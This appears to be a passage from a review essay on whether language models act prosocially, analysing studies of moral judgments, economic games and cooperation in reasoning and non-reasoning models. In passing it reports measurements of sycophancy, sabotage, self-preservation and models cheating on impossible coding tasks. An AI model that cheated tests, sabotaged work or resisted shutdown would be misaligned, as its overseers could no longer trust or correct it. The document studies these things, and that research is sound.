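where $E$ is 1 for a configuration with extended reasoning and 0 otherwise. The last term is the interaction, and its positive sign means that reasoning helps large models less. If $S$ is in billions, extended reasoning reduces the distance by about 31 per cent at 1 billion parameters and 10 per cent at 100 billion. At 1,000 billion it makes almost no difference.

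$E$ groups separately trained reasoning models with ordinary models run in thinking mode. Its coefficient therefore mixes the effects of reasoning training, other post-training and thinking at the time of use.

Release date had no detectable effect on moral agreement once the regression included model size ($p = 0.76$). Newer training methods may therefore not improve moral agreement in models of a given size. But 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, and Takemoto warns that this range may be too short to reveal gradual improvement.

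None of this measures conduct, because a model that says the car should swerve gives up nothing and helps nobody. A capable model can learn how people tend to answer just as it learns other facts about them. Human preferences are also a questionable standard of prosociality, since two of the nine factors are social status and physical fitness. If people tended to spare the fit and the prosperous, a model that ignored fitness and status would count as less aligned. Takemoto's results are good evidence that larger models better match the average human verdict, but those models could still be more selfish or less honest when they act.

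### What play in an economic game shows

Economic games are closer to real behavior, because the model makes a choice that affects another player. But the effects are usually imaginary, and the games are famous. The prisoner's dilemma sets up the same conflict as Li and Shirado's shared-pot game, but with two players, who each choose to cooperate or defect. Textbooks give mutual defection as the solution because it is the only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. A model might defect because it takes the prompt for an exercise with a known answer. OpenAI's o1 may have kept its money in the shared-pot game for the same reason.

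*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) offers indirect evidence. It compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers to see which better predicted human players' choices. The predictions came from the probabilities each model gave to words such as "accept" and "reject" at each decision. In games with several rounds, the base model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, the post-trained model predicted better in 57 of 71, and its predictions also correlated more strongly with the Nash equilibrium (0.41 on average, against 0.28 for base models).

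The same reversal occurred within a single bargaining game. Post-trained models won 61 comparisons to 32 in the opening round but lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training may reinforce textbook answers to one-shot games, which are more common in training text than long exchanges between particular players.

They call this a "normative bias", but the term covers two kinds of norm that conflict in the prisoner's dilemma. People who rate a model's answers may approve of cooperation, while game theory prescribes defection. The closer fit to Nash equilibria supports only the game-theoretic sense. Shapira and colleagues also stress that predicting is different from playing, and a model could predict that other people will defect and still cooperate itself. The study makes it more plausible that models defect because they learned the textbook answer,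 but it doesn't show that any model defected for that reason.

A model can cooperate for different reasons. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tried to separate concern for others from the expectation of getting something back. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in an imaginary economy where models earn credits by doing tasks. Each model pays ten credits a round for upkeep, and the platform shuts down any instance (a running copy of a model) whose balance falls below zero. Each round, the model chooses between packages that pay different amounts to itself and to another instance.

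Perrault and Wilder then varied one feature at a time. If a model becomes more generous when future partners will see its choices, reputation probably explains part of its generosity. If it treats two partners differently even though helping either would benefit it equally, it probably places more value on one partner's welfare, apart from any benefit to itself.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable could look equally cooperative for different reasons. When choices were private and the partner was a "fork" of the model, both valued the partner's credits as much as their own. But GPT-5.6 Sol became more generous to its partners overall when its choices were public, while Fable hardly changed and was generous to nearly everyone in either case. Perrault and Wilder concluded that Fable's cooperation mostly did not depend on getting something in return, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's did unless the partner seemed close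 enough to itself. (In one public condition Fable refused to answer 43 of 48 prompts, so that result rests on five answers.)

Small changes in wording had large effects. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to give 10,000 extra credits to its "continuation", but almost never did so for its "fork", although the prompts were otherwise the same. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM cooperated much less when the prompt announced a repeated evaluation that would measure success by the model's average credits. Because the prompt defined success, they may have been pursuing the stated goal rather than acting selfishly because they were being tested.

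A model's written reasoning doesn't always show its motive. Several changes in GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour barely appeared in the summaries of its reasoning. Perrault and Wilder therefore recommend drawing conclusions from several experiments that rest on different assumptions. They also expect results from any one setting to predict behaviour in others only weakly, because current models' behaviour depends so much on framing.

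Economic games are still useful tests even if a model's choices reflect a guess about what the user wants. Models in real use also have to make such guesses, and a wrong one can harm someone even if the model had no selfish motive. A cooperation rate measures prosocial conduct under a particular prompt. Comparing two models is harder, because capability training may make a model better at recognising a textbook game. Its cooperation rate would then fall in the laboratory, but perhaps not in a negotiation that doesn't resemble the textbook game. Testing both models with the same payoffs in a disguised setting would help to show whether a lower rate comes from recognising the game or from a broader decline in cooperation.

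### Whether prosociality is one trait

If cooperation, honesty and harmlessness rose and fell together, a good test of one would measure all three. Petrova and Burden found something close to this. They gave 24 models 904 conversational scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including sycophancy, privacy protection and sabotage, and had Claude Opus 4.5 rate every response from 1 to 5. The correlations between behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3 per cent of them were positive. A single component explained 60.2 per cent of the variance. Self-preservation was the exception, with a slightly negative weight on that component (−0.11).

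Across the 19 models with both scores, this general factor had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability benchmarks. The 2024 correlations for sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI had the opposite sign. Capability could explain part of the agreement between behaviours, but probably not all of it. If capability affects the behaviours only through the general factor, removing capability's influence would lower the average correlation from 0.54 to roughly 0.33.

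Differences in developers' safety training may also explain some of the agreement. A company that invests heavily in safety training is likely to improve many behaviours at once, and Petrova and Burden acknowledge that this could produce a common factor even if the behaviours are not otherwise connected. Using one judge for all 37 behaviours could have a similar effect if it consistently gives higher scores to a certain style of answer. The judge's scores agreed well with human ratings ($r = 0.84$), but its reasons for low scores often differed from those people gave.

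Studies that combine separately built tests find much less evidence of a single underlying trait. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark from which items it passed and how hard those items were. A single factor explained 47 per cent of the variation between models and fitted the data poorly. Three factors explained 77 per cent: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on context.

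Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. Strictness isn't quite the same as harmlessness, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on a test of answering harmless questions. The truthfulness factor is based partly on TruthfulQA, which measures accuracy more than honesty because its questions are about common misconceptions. The result shows that refusing requests and answering accurately are separate, but not how honesty relates to either.

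Jagadeesh and colleagues compared alignment tests across OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, so differences between companies could not affect the results. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, more than chance would produce but far below Petrova and Burden's 0.54. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of 0.22 between benchmarks for AI agents and declined to infer a common safety factor.

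Tests with the same label can also disagree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, tests of the same concept ranked models consistently if they measured capability, but not if they measured safety. A concept such as safety may have several dimensions, so the study doesn't attribute the inconsistency to poor test design. *Perturbation Probing* gives some sign of these separate dimensions inside models. In the nine models it examined, the internal directions associated with sycophancy and with safety had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. In Young's geometry, the two would be partly linked but far from identical.

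Correlations across released models mostly reflect which traits developers happened to improve together. Training experiments can show whether changing one trait changes the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues' model trained with 5 per cent beneficial data beat its baseline on 44 of 53 alignment tests, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all 53. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, and scores on three tests fell significantly. In a stricter version, the extra data came only from conversations about health, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On one of these, which checks whether the model cheats when given impossible coding tasks, its score rose from 0.136 to 0.400 (higher means less cheating). So traits that vary almost independently across releases can still improve together when training rewards good conduct directly. This doesn't show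 that they would get worse together under capability training, which rewards something else.

Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, examined side effects more directly. They steered four models towards or away from one value at a time, for example strengthening security or suppressing hedonism, and measured what happened to ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The models rated how acceptable various actions were, before and after steering. For each pair of values $u$ and $w$, Chen and Shen calculated the correlation $R_{uw}$ between their shifts across scenarios. They summarised all the pairs as

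$$\mathrm{nVAT} = \frac{\lVert R \rVert_F}{\sqrt{10}},$$

where $\lVert R \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all the squared correlations. A higher number means that the values move together more.

When models were steered by prompt, nVAT was between 0.09 and 0.15, and conformity, tradition and security were often among the values most tied to the others. Chen and Shen interpret this as a systematic trade-off, but the links look weak. The reported figures must exclude each value's perfect correlation with itself, since including it would make nVAT at least 1. If the formula otherwise holds, the typical correlation between two different values was only 0.03 to 0.05. The measure also doesn't distinguish good shifts from bad ones, and it is based on rated judgments, so, like the Moral Machine, it doesn't show how models behave.

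Cooperation is the least tested part of prosociality, which is supposedly a single trait. Petrova and Burden's scenarios include coordination between agents, but none of Fonseca Rivera's eight benchmarks tests cooperation. How often a model refuses harmful requests is therefore little basis for predicting whether it will share a pot of money, and neither result can replace a test of whether it lies.

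## Cooperation in models that reason before acting

Most of the evidence that reasoning makes language models less cooperative comes from public goods games, such as the shared-pot game, and the prisoner's dilemma. In both, a player who cares only about their own points in the current round should refuse to cooperate. The case for refusing is weaker when the same players meet again, which explains much of the disagreement between studies.

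### The games and their payoffs

In Li and Shirado's public goods game, each of the four players starts with 100 points and either keeps them all or puts them all into the pot, which the experimenters double and share equally. If $k$ of the other three players contribute, a player earns

$$50(k+1) \text{ by contributing}, \qquad 100 + 50k \text{ by keeping}.$$

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
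|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

A player always earns 50 more points by keeping their points than by contributing them. But each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so if all four players contribute, they earn 200 each, and if none do, they earn 100 each. A lone free-rider, who keeps the points while the other three contribute, gets 250, and a lone contributor gets 50.

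Their prisoner's dilemma has two players with 100 points each. Each player either keeps the points or gives all 100 to the partner, who receives double. If both give, both end up with 200, and if both keep, both end up with 100. If only one gives, the giver ends up with nothing and the partner with 300. Keeping therefore earns a player 100 more points, whatever the partner does.

Now suppose the two play repeatedly, and one stops giving, after which the partner never gives again. The player who stopped earns 300 points in that round and 100 in each later round, instead of the 200 per round that continued giving would have earned. That player is 100 points ahead after one round, level after two, and behind from the third onwards. So a selfish player who calculates well should keep the points in a single game, but will often do better by giving in a repeated one.

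### Thinking in steps

Li and Shirado took their title from *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, a study of people by Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012). In that study, people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. Rand and colleagues concluded that people may cooperate intuitively, and that reflection can lead them to suppress that impulse and act selfishly.

Researchers still dispute whether people's first impulse is generous. Rand defended a version of this theory in 2016 with a statistical review of many experiments. In the same year, Capraro and Cococcioni argued that extreme time pressure and mental exhaustion make people more selfish, which is hard to reconcile with a generous first impulse. Decision speed is also weak evidence by itself, because people who decide quickly may differ from slower people in other ways.

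Researchers can vary how much the same language model reasons before it acts. Li and Shirado had GPT-4o play a single public goods game, with 100 trials in each condition. It contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly. When it first worked through five or six written steps, the rate was about 60 per cent lower, and with 15 steps it contributed in only 33 per cent of trials. In a separate test, asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut the contribution rate by 57.7 per cent.

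GPT-4o's weights were the same throughout, so differences in training can't explain these falls in cooperation, but the content of the reasoning might. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and one five-step list ended with an instruction to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The game's instructions didn't tell the model to put itself first, so that step gave it a selfish goal as well as more time to think. The reflection test has a different weakness, because a model may take a request to reconsider as a hint that its first answer was wrong. It seems safest to conclude only that these kinds of deliberation made GPT-4o less cooperative.

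### Four pairs of models

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of released models, again with 100 trials per game. They included the dictator game, in which the model decides how many of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none and makes no choice.

| Ordinary → reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma (times cooperated) | Public goods game (times cooperated) | Dictator game (average points given) |
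|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 | 49.6 → 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 | 47.3 → 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 | 48.8 → 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 | 41.0 → 32.1 |

All twelve comparisons show a fall in cooperation, but its size varies widely. The first three pairs each consist of two related models, which Li and Shirado inferred had similar foundations because they were released close together. The differences within these pairs may therefore also reflect other changes in post-training. Only the Claude pair uses the same weights with and without thinking. Thinking lowered Claude's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by 4 points, while o1 cooperated 79 points less than GPT-4o.

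Thinking at the time of use could account for much of the difference in cooperation between GPT-4o and o1. Just writing out 15 steps lowered GPT-4o's cooperation in the public goods game by 63 points, which is most of the 76-point gap between the two models. Claude's results are not enough to conclude that thinking matters little and training matters a lot, because Claude is one model from one developer and nobody can infer from it how o1 would behave without its chain of thought.

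DeepSeek-V3, which had no reasoning training, cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, so a model can defect without such training. V3's low score also left almost no room for R1 to score lower. Yet V3 gave away nearly half its points in the dictator game, so it doesn't look generally selfish. It may have treated the prisoner's dilemma as a puzzle with a textbook solution. The dictator game is better evidence of a difference between the two models, because R1 had plenty of room to score lower there and gave 21 points less than V3.

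The size of the effect also depends on the game. The OpenAI pair had the second-largest fall in cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but the smallest in the dictator game, where Claude's fall was slightly larger.

A later study, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), found that reasoning had no consistent effect on cooperation across ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games with different returns. R1 was more cooperative than V3, the reverse of Li and Shirado's result, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about equally with thinking on and off. Thinking raised scores for strategic depth in both pairs, as it did in Claude Haiku 4.5, so a model can become more strategic without becoming less cooperative.

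Li and Shirado also tested whether models would spend points to punish bad behaviour. In one game, a player gains 30 points by making another lose 50, and the model can spend 6 points to take 30 from the first player. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. With reasoning, Gemini's rate fell from 100 to 81, but DeepSeek's rose from 95 to 100. Reasoning thus affected punishment less consistently than it affected giving.

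### Ten rounds in mixed groups

To see how these models interact, Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four, in every possible mix, and had each group play ten rounds of the public goods game. They ran each mix 100 times. The models weren't told how many rounds there would be, but after each round they learned how many others had contributed.

Groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 models earned 740. These figures appear to be each group's total gain beyond its starting points. Each contribution adds 100 points, and four players can make 40 contributions in ten rounds, so a group could gain at most 4,000. On that reading, the GPT-4o groups made about 39 of the 40 possible contributions and the o1 groups about 7.

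In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 models earned less overall. As the rounds went on, GPT-4o contributed less, while o1 contributed somewhat more. Groups with two of each model began at 57.5 per cent cooperation and ended below 50 per cent.

Li and Shirado suggest that the "calculated greed" may come from the history of reasoning techniques, some of which researchers developed to beat people at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. This explanation seems doubtful for current reasoning models, because RLVR mostly uses problems in mathematics and code, which have no opponent.

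### Seven agents who can punish one another

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer and more complicated public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens per round and could contribute as many as it liked. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among the group, so in a group of seven, a contributor got back only about 0.23 of each token it contributed.

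Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to give another agent one token or take three away. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all agents cooperated fully, and 40 if all of them free-rode. In the table, a decision is free-riding if the agent contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Mean contribution (of 20) | Free-riding (% of decisions) | Mean payoff per round |
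|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0 | 46.83 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 0 | 41.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 0 | 45.71 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0 | 48.07 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 29.52 | 36.95 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 0 | 41.47 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 7.24 | 43.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51.43 | 43.49 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69.33 | 39.83 |

All four ordinary models contributed more on average than any of the reasoning models. However, every reasoning model tested came from OpenAI, so the comparison partly reflects one company's post-training. People in the 2006 experiment that inspired the game contributed 18.3 tokens, close to Llama's figure. DeepSeek-V3 never free-rode in this game, although it had almost always defected in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma.

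The three o3-mini rows come closest to a same-weights comparison, because they show one model at three levels of reasoning effort. Its mean contribution rose with effort, from 9.28 to 11.07 to 12.57 tokens, whereas GPT-4o contributed less as it took more steps. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly stayed near 10 tokens, but at high effort it split between contributing at least 15 tokens (66 per cent of decisions) and free-riding (30 per cent, the highest free-riding rate of the three effort levels).

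High effort also produced the lowest payoff of any row, less than the agents would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Free-riding can't be the reason, because the group's earnings before sanctions depend only on its total contributions. Without punishment, each agent would have earned about

$$40 + 0.6 \times 12.57 \approx 47.5$$

tokens a round. The missing 10.6 tokens probably went on punishment, which destroys four tokens at a time, one from the punisher and three from the target. The same sum gives 48.2 for GPT-4o, which hardly ever punished and earned 48.07. At high effort, then, o3-mini seems to have been both more generous on average and more destructive. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran that setting only once, as they did o1-preview, so the pattern may not be reliable.

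The agents' explanations suggest that their choices depended on experience as well as calculation. One o1-mini agent joined the sanctioning group in the first round and contributed 10 tokens, but other agents punished it so heavily that it finished the round with a loss. In the second round it moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing. It later cited the early punishment as a reason to stay there.

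Ordinary models may also have cooperated sometimes because they miscalculated their payoffs. A Llama agent wrote that contributing everything would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". But each token it contributed returned only 0.23, so it would lose by contributing unless the difference was made up by rewards, which it did mention as a possibility, or by other agents' later contributions. In the models that sustained cooperation, 84.5 per cent of the explanations for contributions cited maximising payoffs. A model that calculates better could therefore cooperate less without caring any less about the other agents.

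Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether the wording of the game mattered by describing it as a community project. Llama's behaviour hardly changed, but o1-mini's free-riding fell from 69.3 to 45.7 per cent. They concluded that the basic behaviours persisted. That is reasonable, but o1-mini may also free-ride partly because it recognises a familiar exercise, which would fit a fall of a third. However, the fall comes from a single run, and o1-mini's results varied a great deal between runs. In another run, with a larger multiplier that made contributions more valuable to everyone, its free-riding rose to 90.5 per cent.

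### When the same partner comes back

People cooperate much more when they expect to meet the same partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1 per cent of decisions with fixed partners and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. Several models cooperated at nearly the same rate in both conditions, and Qwen cooperated every time. An ordinary model that cooperates almost every time is therefore more cooperative than people, and may be cooperating regardless of the situation.

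Newer reasoning models are highly responsive to their partners. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, presented as a choice between a green and a blue investment project. Two cooperators earned 5 points each, two defectors earned 3 each, and a lone defector earned 7 and left the cooperator with 2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56.7 per cent of decisions, GPT-5.2 in 54.4 and Gemini 3 in 52.3. The older, ordinary models ranged from 42.9 per cent for GPT-4o to 56.8 for Claude 3.5, so the reasoning models weren't less cooperative overall.

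The average cooperation rate of about half depends largely on the mix of partners chosen for the experiment. The partners were computer scripts, half of them "generous" and half "extortionate". A generous script rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. An extortionate one cooperated just enough to encourage the model to cooperate, while taking advantage of it. The reasoning models cooperated in 91.2 per cent of decisions with generous partners and 17.7 per cent with extortionate ones. A partner's reputation had a smaller effect, as the models cooperated in 61.9 per cent of decisions when it was good and 41.5 per cent when it was bad. The partner's facial expression had no clear overall effect.

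De Melo and colleagues say that reasoning models gave more weight to the partner's strategy than ordinary models did, but their effect sizes support this only for Google's models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of strategy rose from 0.318 in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.863 in Gemini 3, but hardly changed in Claude (0.957 to 0.954) or GPT (0.717 to 0.685).

This is a very different game from Li and Shirado's. Against a partner who rewards cooperation, a selfish player should cooperate for most of the 20 rounds. The last round is closer to a single game, because the models knew that no later round would follow. Adding up the last-round decisions with generous partners gives these cooperation rates:

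| Family | Older, ordinary model | Newer, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 → Sonnet 4.6 | 351 of 351 (100%) | 90 of 90 (100%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 3 | 257 of 351 (73%) | 55 of 90 (61%) |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5.2 | 252 of 351 (72%) | 0 of 90 (0%) |

The results for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resemble those from single games. GPT-5.2 and Claude had almost the same overall cooperation rate, but GPT-5.2 stopped cooperating at the end of the game, once it had nothing further to gain, while Claude kept cooperating. People with generous partners cooperated in 52 per cent of last rounds.

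De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the two generations differ in much more than reasoning, including scale, training data and safety tuning. The reasoning models also had to explain every decision during testing, while the ordinary models did so only in a separate set of runs, because asking for explanations can change behaviour.

De Melo and colleagues also used a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The ordinary models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, often because they were copying an uncooperative partner. The reasoning models cooperated every time. They still did so, with a single exception, when their thinking effort was set to a minimum, which suggests that much of the improvement came from training rather than from thinking longer during the game. Better reasoning made these models more cooperative when cooperation was in their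 own interest.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that reasoning can favour cooperation between similar players. Models playing the prisoner's dilemma received a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar their partner was to them. With Li and Shirado's payoffs, if the partner will make the same choice with probability $s$, giving earns $200s$ points on average and keeping earns $300 - 200s$, so giving is better when $s$ is above 0.75. Greater reasoning effort brought the models' choices closer to the study's formal model of cooperation between similar players. Cooperation based on similarity became much harder with more than two players.

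Reasoning before acting doesn't always lead models to defect. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), copies of seven models played repeated games for up to 500 rounds, writing out their reasoning each time, whether or not they could see past rounds. The prompt gave a 99 per cent chance of another round and told the models to aim for long-term rewards. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 2.9 per cent of public goods decisions when it could see no past rounds, and in 99.8 per cent when it could see two. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, went from 0 to 75.4 per cent.

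But longer histories often undermined cooperation. GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate in the same game fell to 4 per cent when it could see 80 rounds, while Llama's stayed at 100 per cent. The content of the history seems to matter more than its length. In a trust game, where players decide whether to risk points on each other, replacing most of the real record with invented rounds of mutual cooperation restored much of the lost cooperation.

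Removing the written reasoning generally made the models less sensitive to long histories. In the most extreme case, Llama cooperated in every round without reasoning and in 6.9 per cent of rounds with it. This result may not be typical, because the study chose the game with the largest effect for each model. In the other three games, Llama cooperated in every round even when it reasoned over the same 80-round history. *The Memory Curse* suggests that written reasoning gives a model more room to list past defections, which it then uses to justify retaliation.

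### Training a model and then testing it

All the comparisons so far involve finished models. In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues came closer to a before-and-after experiment by testing seven open model families at three stages of training. In the repeated public goods game with 40 visible rounds, models contributed 17 to 24 percentage points less after supervised fine-tuning than before it.

Part of this fall may reflect a better understanding of the game. The pretrained models contributed 59.8 per cent of the time when each unit returned 0.8 to its contributor, and 57.2 per cent when it returned only 0.4. After fine-tuning, the rates were 43.2 and 33.7 per cent, so the models responded more to how much of each contribution they would get back.

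Models also responded more to the future as they went through more training. In a game about sharing a limited resource, Liu and colleagues told models either that the current round was the last or that another was 99 per cent likely. The prospect of another round made pretrained models show restraint 6 percentage points more often. The increase was 14 points after fine-tuning and 25 after the last training stage. This fits the results from finished models, where training seems to make cooperation depend more on the situation.

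The last stage even raised cooperation in single public goods games, by an average of 8.6 points over fine-tuning alone (95 per cent interval roughly 2 to 15 points, seven families). In repeated games the average difference was close to zero. These averages are weak evidence about RLVR, because only DeepSeekMath had reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics. Of the other six families, four used DPO and two used RLHF, both of which train on preferences. In Nemotron-Cascade, which Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages, a later round of reinforcement learning for following instructions raised average cooperation in both single and repeated games.

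*The Memory Curse* includes an experiment that trains a model directly on reasoning. The researchers took Mistral-7B, whose cooperation had declined with longer histories in all four games, and fine-tuned it on reasoning traces from the public goods game. They selected traces that looked ahead to long-term consequences, without selecting for the final choice. These are the cooperation rates with 80 visible rounds:

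| Game | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 85.3 | 100.0 |
| Trust game | 34.8 | 100.0 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 16.6 | 95.9 |

In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a sum, and the one who names less earns a bonus at the other's expense. The training data contained no examples from this game, the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma, so the gain in cooperation carried over to new situations. The model became more cooperative without losing mathematical ability, and did slightly better on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

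Mistral may have learned to look ahead or simply to cooperate, and the results in new games fit either explanation. The researchers didn't select the training traces by their final choice, but 98 per cent of the traces ended in cooperation. Training a control model on equally cooperative traces without the forward-looking reasoning would help to separate the two explanations.

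## Cooperation across developers and model generations

If capability training steadily reduced cooperation, each developer's newer models should cooperate less than its older ones. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers. The models played 38 games, ten of which measured cooperation, and made 826,990 decisions in 51,906 trials. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds.

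Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters and shuffled the order of the options. Shuffling matters because option order can change how often a model cooperates. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open models and found that swapping the order of two options lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 points.

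Average cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores varied much less for coordination games, where players gain by matching their choices (0.62 to 0.85), and for strategic depth, which is roughly how well a model anticipates other players' reasoning (0.54 to 0.90).

Affonso's figure of a 48-fold gap in cooperation exaggerates the difference because it comes from dividing by a number as small as 1.5. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is a fairer comparison. It is 0.06 for coordination, 0.11 for strategic depth and, based on the published rates, about 0.52 for cooperation. So models with similar strategic skill can differ widely in how much they cooperate. But strategic skill varied so little that these results are weak evidence about how a large gain in it would affect cooperation.

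### OpenAI's decline and Google's rise

Affonso reports that cooperation fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over successive OpenAI models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over successive Google models. Both trends come from the companies' smaller, cheaper models. Sorting the published rates by product line gives a less tidy picture:

| Product line | Cooperation rate, oldest to newest (%) |
|---|---|
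| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3, GPT-4.1 38.5, GPT-5 6.3 |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1, GPT-5 1.5 |
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7, GPT-5.3 23.0, GPT-5.4 48.4 |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3, Gemini 2.5 28.5, Gemini 3 56.8 |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2, Gemini 3.1 35.7 |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | 4.5 69.0, 4.6 70.9 |
| Anthropic, Opus | 4.5 70.4, 4.6 71.5 |

Cooperation fell eightfold between OpenAI's small models GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. Affonso's figure of 33-fold compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, a smaller kind of model. Defection less than doubled between the two Mini models, from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, so Affonso is wrong to warn that a company upgrading from one to the other would get a model that defects 33 times more often.

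OpenAI's full-size models show no steady decline in cooperation. GPT-5.3 cooperated much less than GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 recovered most of the loss. Cooperation rose in Google's small models but not in its Pro models, where Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's rates hardly changed between versions 4.5 and 4.6. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative, Google's became more so, and Anthropic's larger models hardly changed, so cooperation seems to vary independently of capability rather than generally fall as capability rises.

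Reasoning training may still have contributed to the fall in cooperation at OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-5 Mini and Nano as reasoning models, unlike GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano, although Affonso's catalogue lists all four as non-thinking. But de Melo and colleagues also class Gemini 3 as a reasoning model, and Gemini 3 Flash cooperated twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. If reasoning training reduced cooperation at OpenAI, something else at Google more than offset any similar effect.

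Affonso tested two models with thinking on and off, and it made almost no difference to how often they cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8 per cent of decisions with thinking off and 39.3 per cent with it on, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 28.5 per cent with it off and 26.5 per cent with it on. Given the published margins of error, thinking is unlikely to have lowered cooperation by more than about 6 points in either model. The test does not measure the effect of reasoning training, because each model had the same training in both settings.

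De Melo and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma is also evidence against a general decline at OpenAI, because GPT-5.2 cooperated more in it than GPT-4o. But a model's cooperation rate depends heavily on the set-up. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 8.3 per cent in Affonso's study, one of the lowest there, but between 43 and 57 per cent with de Melo and colleagues' scripted partners. Llama-3.3-70B contributed more than any other model in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game but cooperated in only 19.9 per cent of its decisions in Affonso's study. Comparing rates from different studies therefore can't establish whether cooperation has changed.

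### Large and small models had different partners

Anthropic's four larger models cooperated about 30 points more than its small model, Haiku 4.5. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training produces more cooperation in more capable models. But the larger models also faced different opponents than Haiku 4.5 did.

Affonso ran two experiments. In the first, 16 mostly cheap models played one another, copies of themselves and a set of fixed strategies, with five trials of each pairing. The fixed strategies included always cooperating, always defecting, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In the second, nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial each. As a result, Opus 4.6's partner had cooperated on the previous move about 72 per cent of the time, and Haiku's only about 50 per cent.

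That difference matters because both models mostly returned what they got:

| Model | Cooperation after partner cooperated (%) | Cooperation after partner defected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8 | 4.8 |
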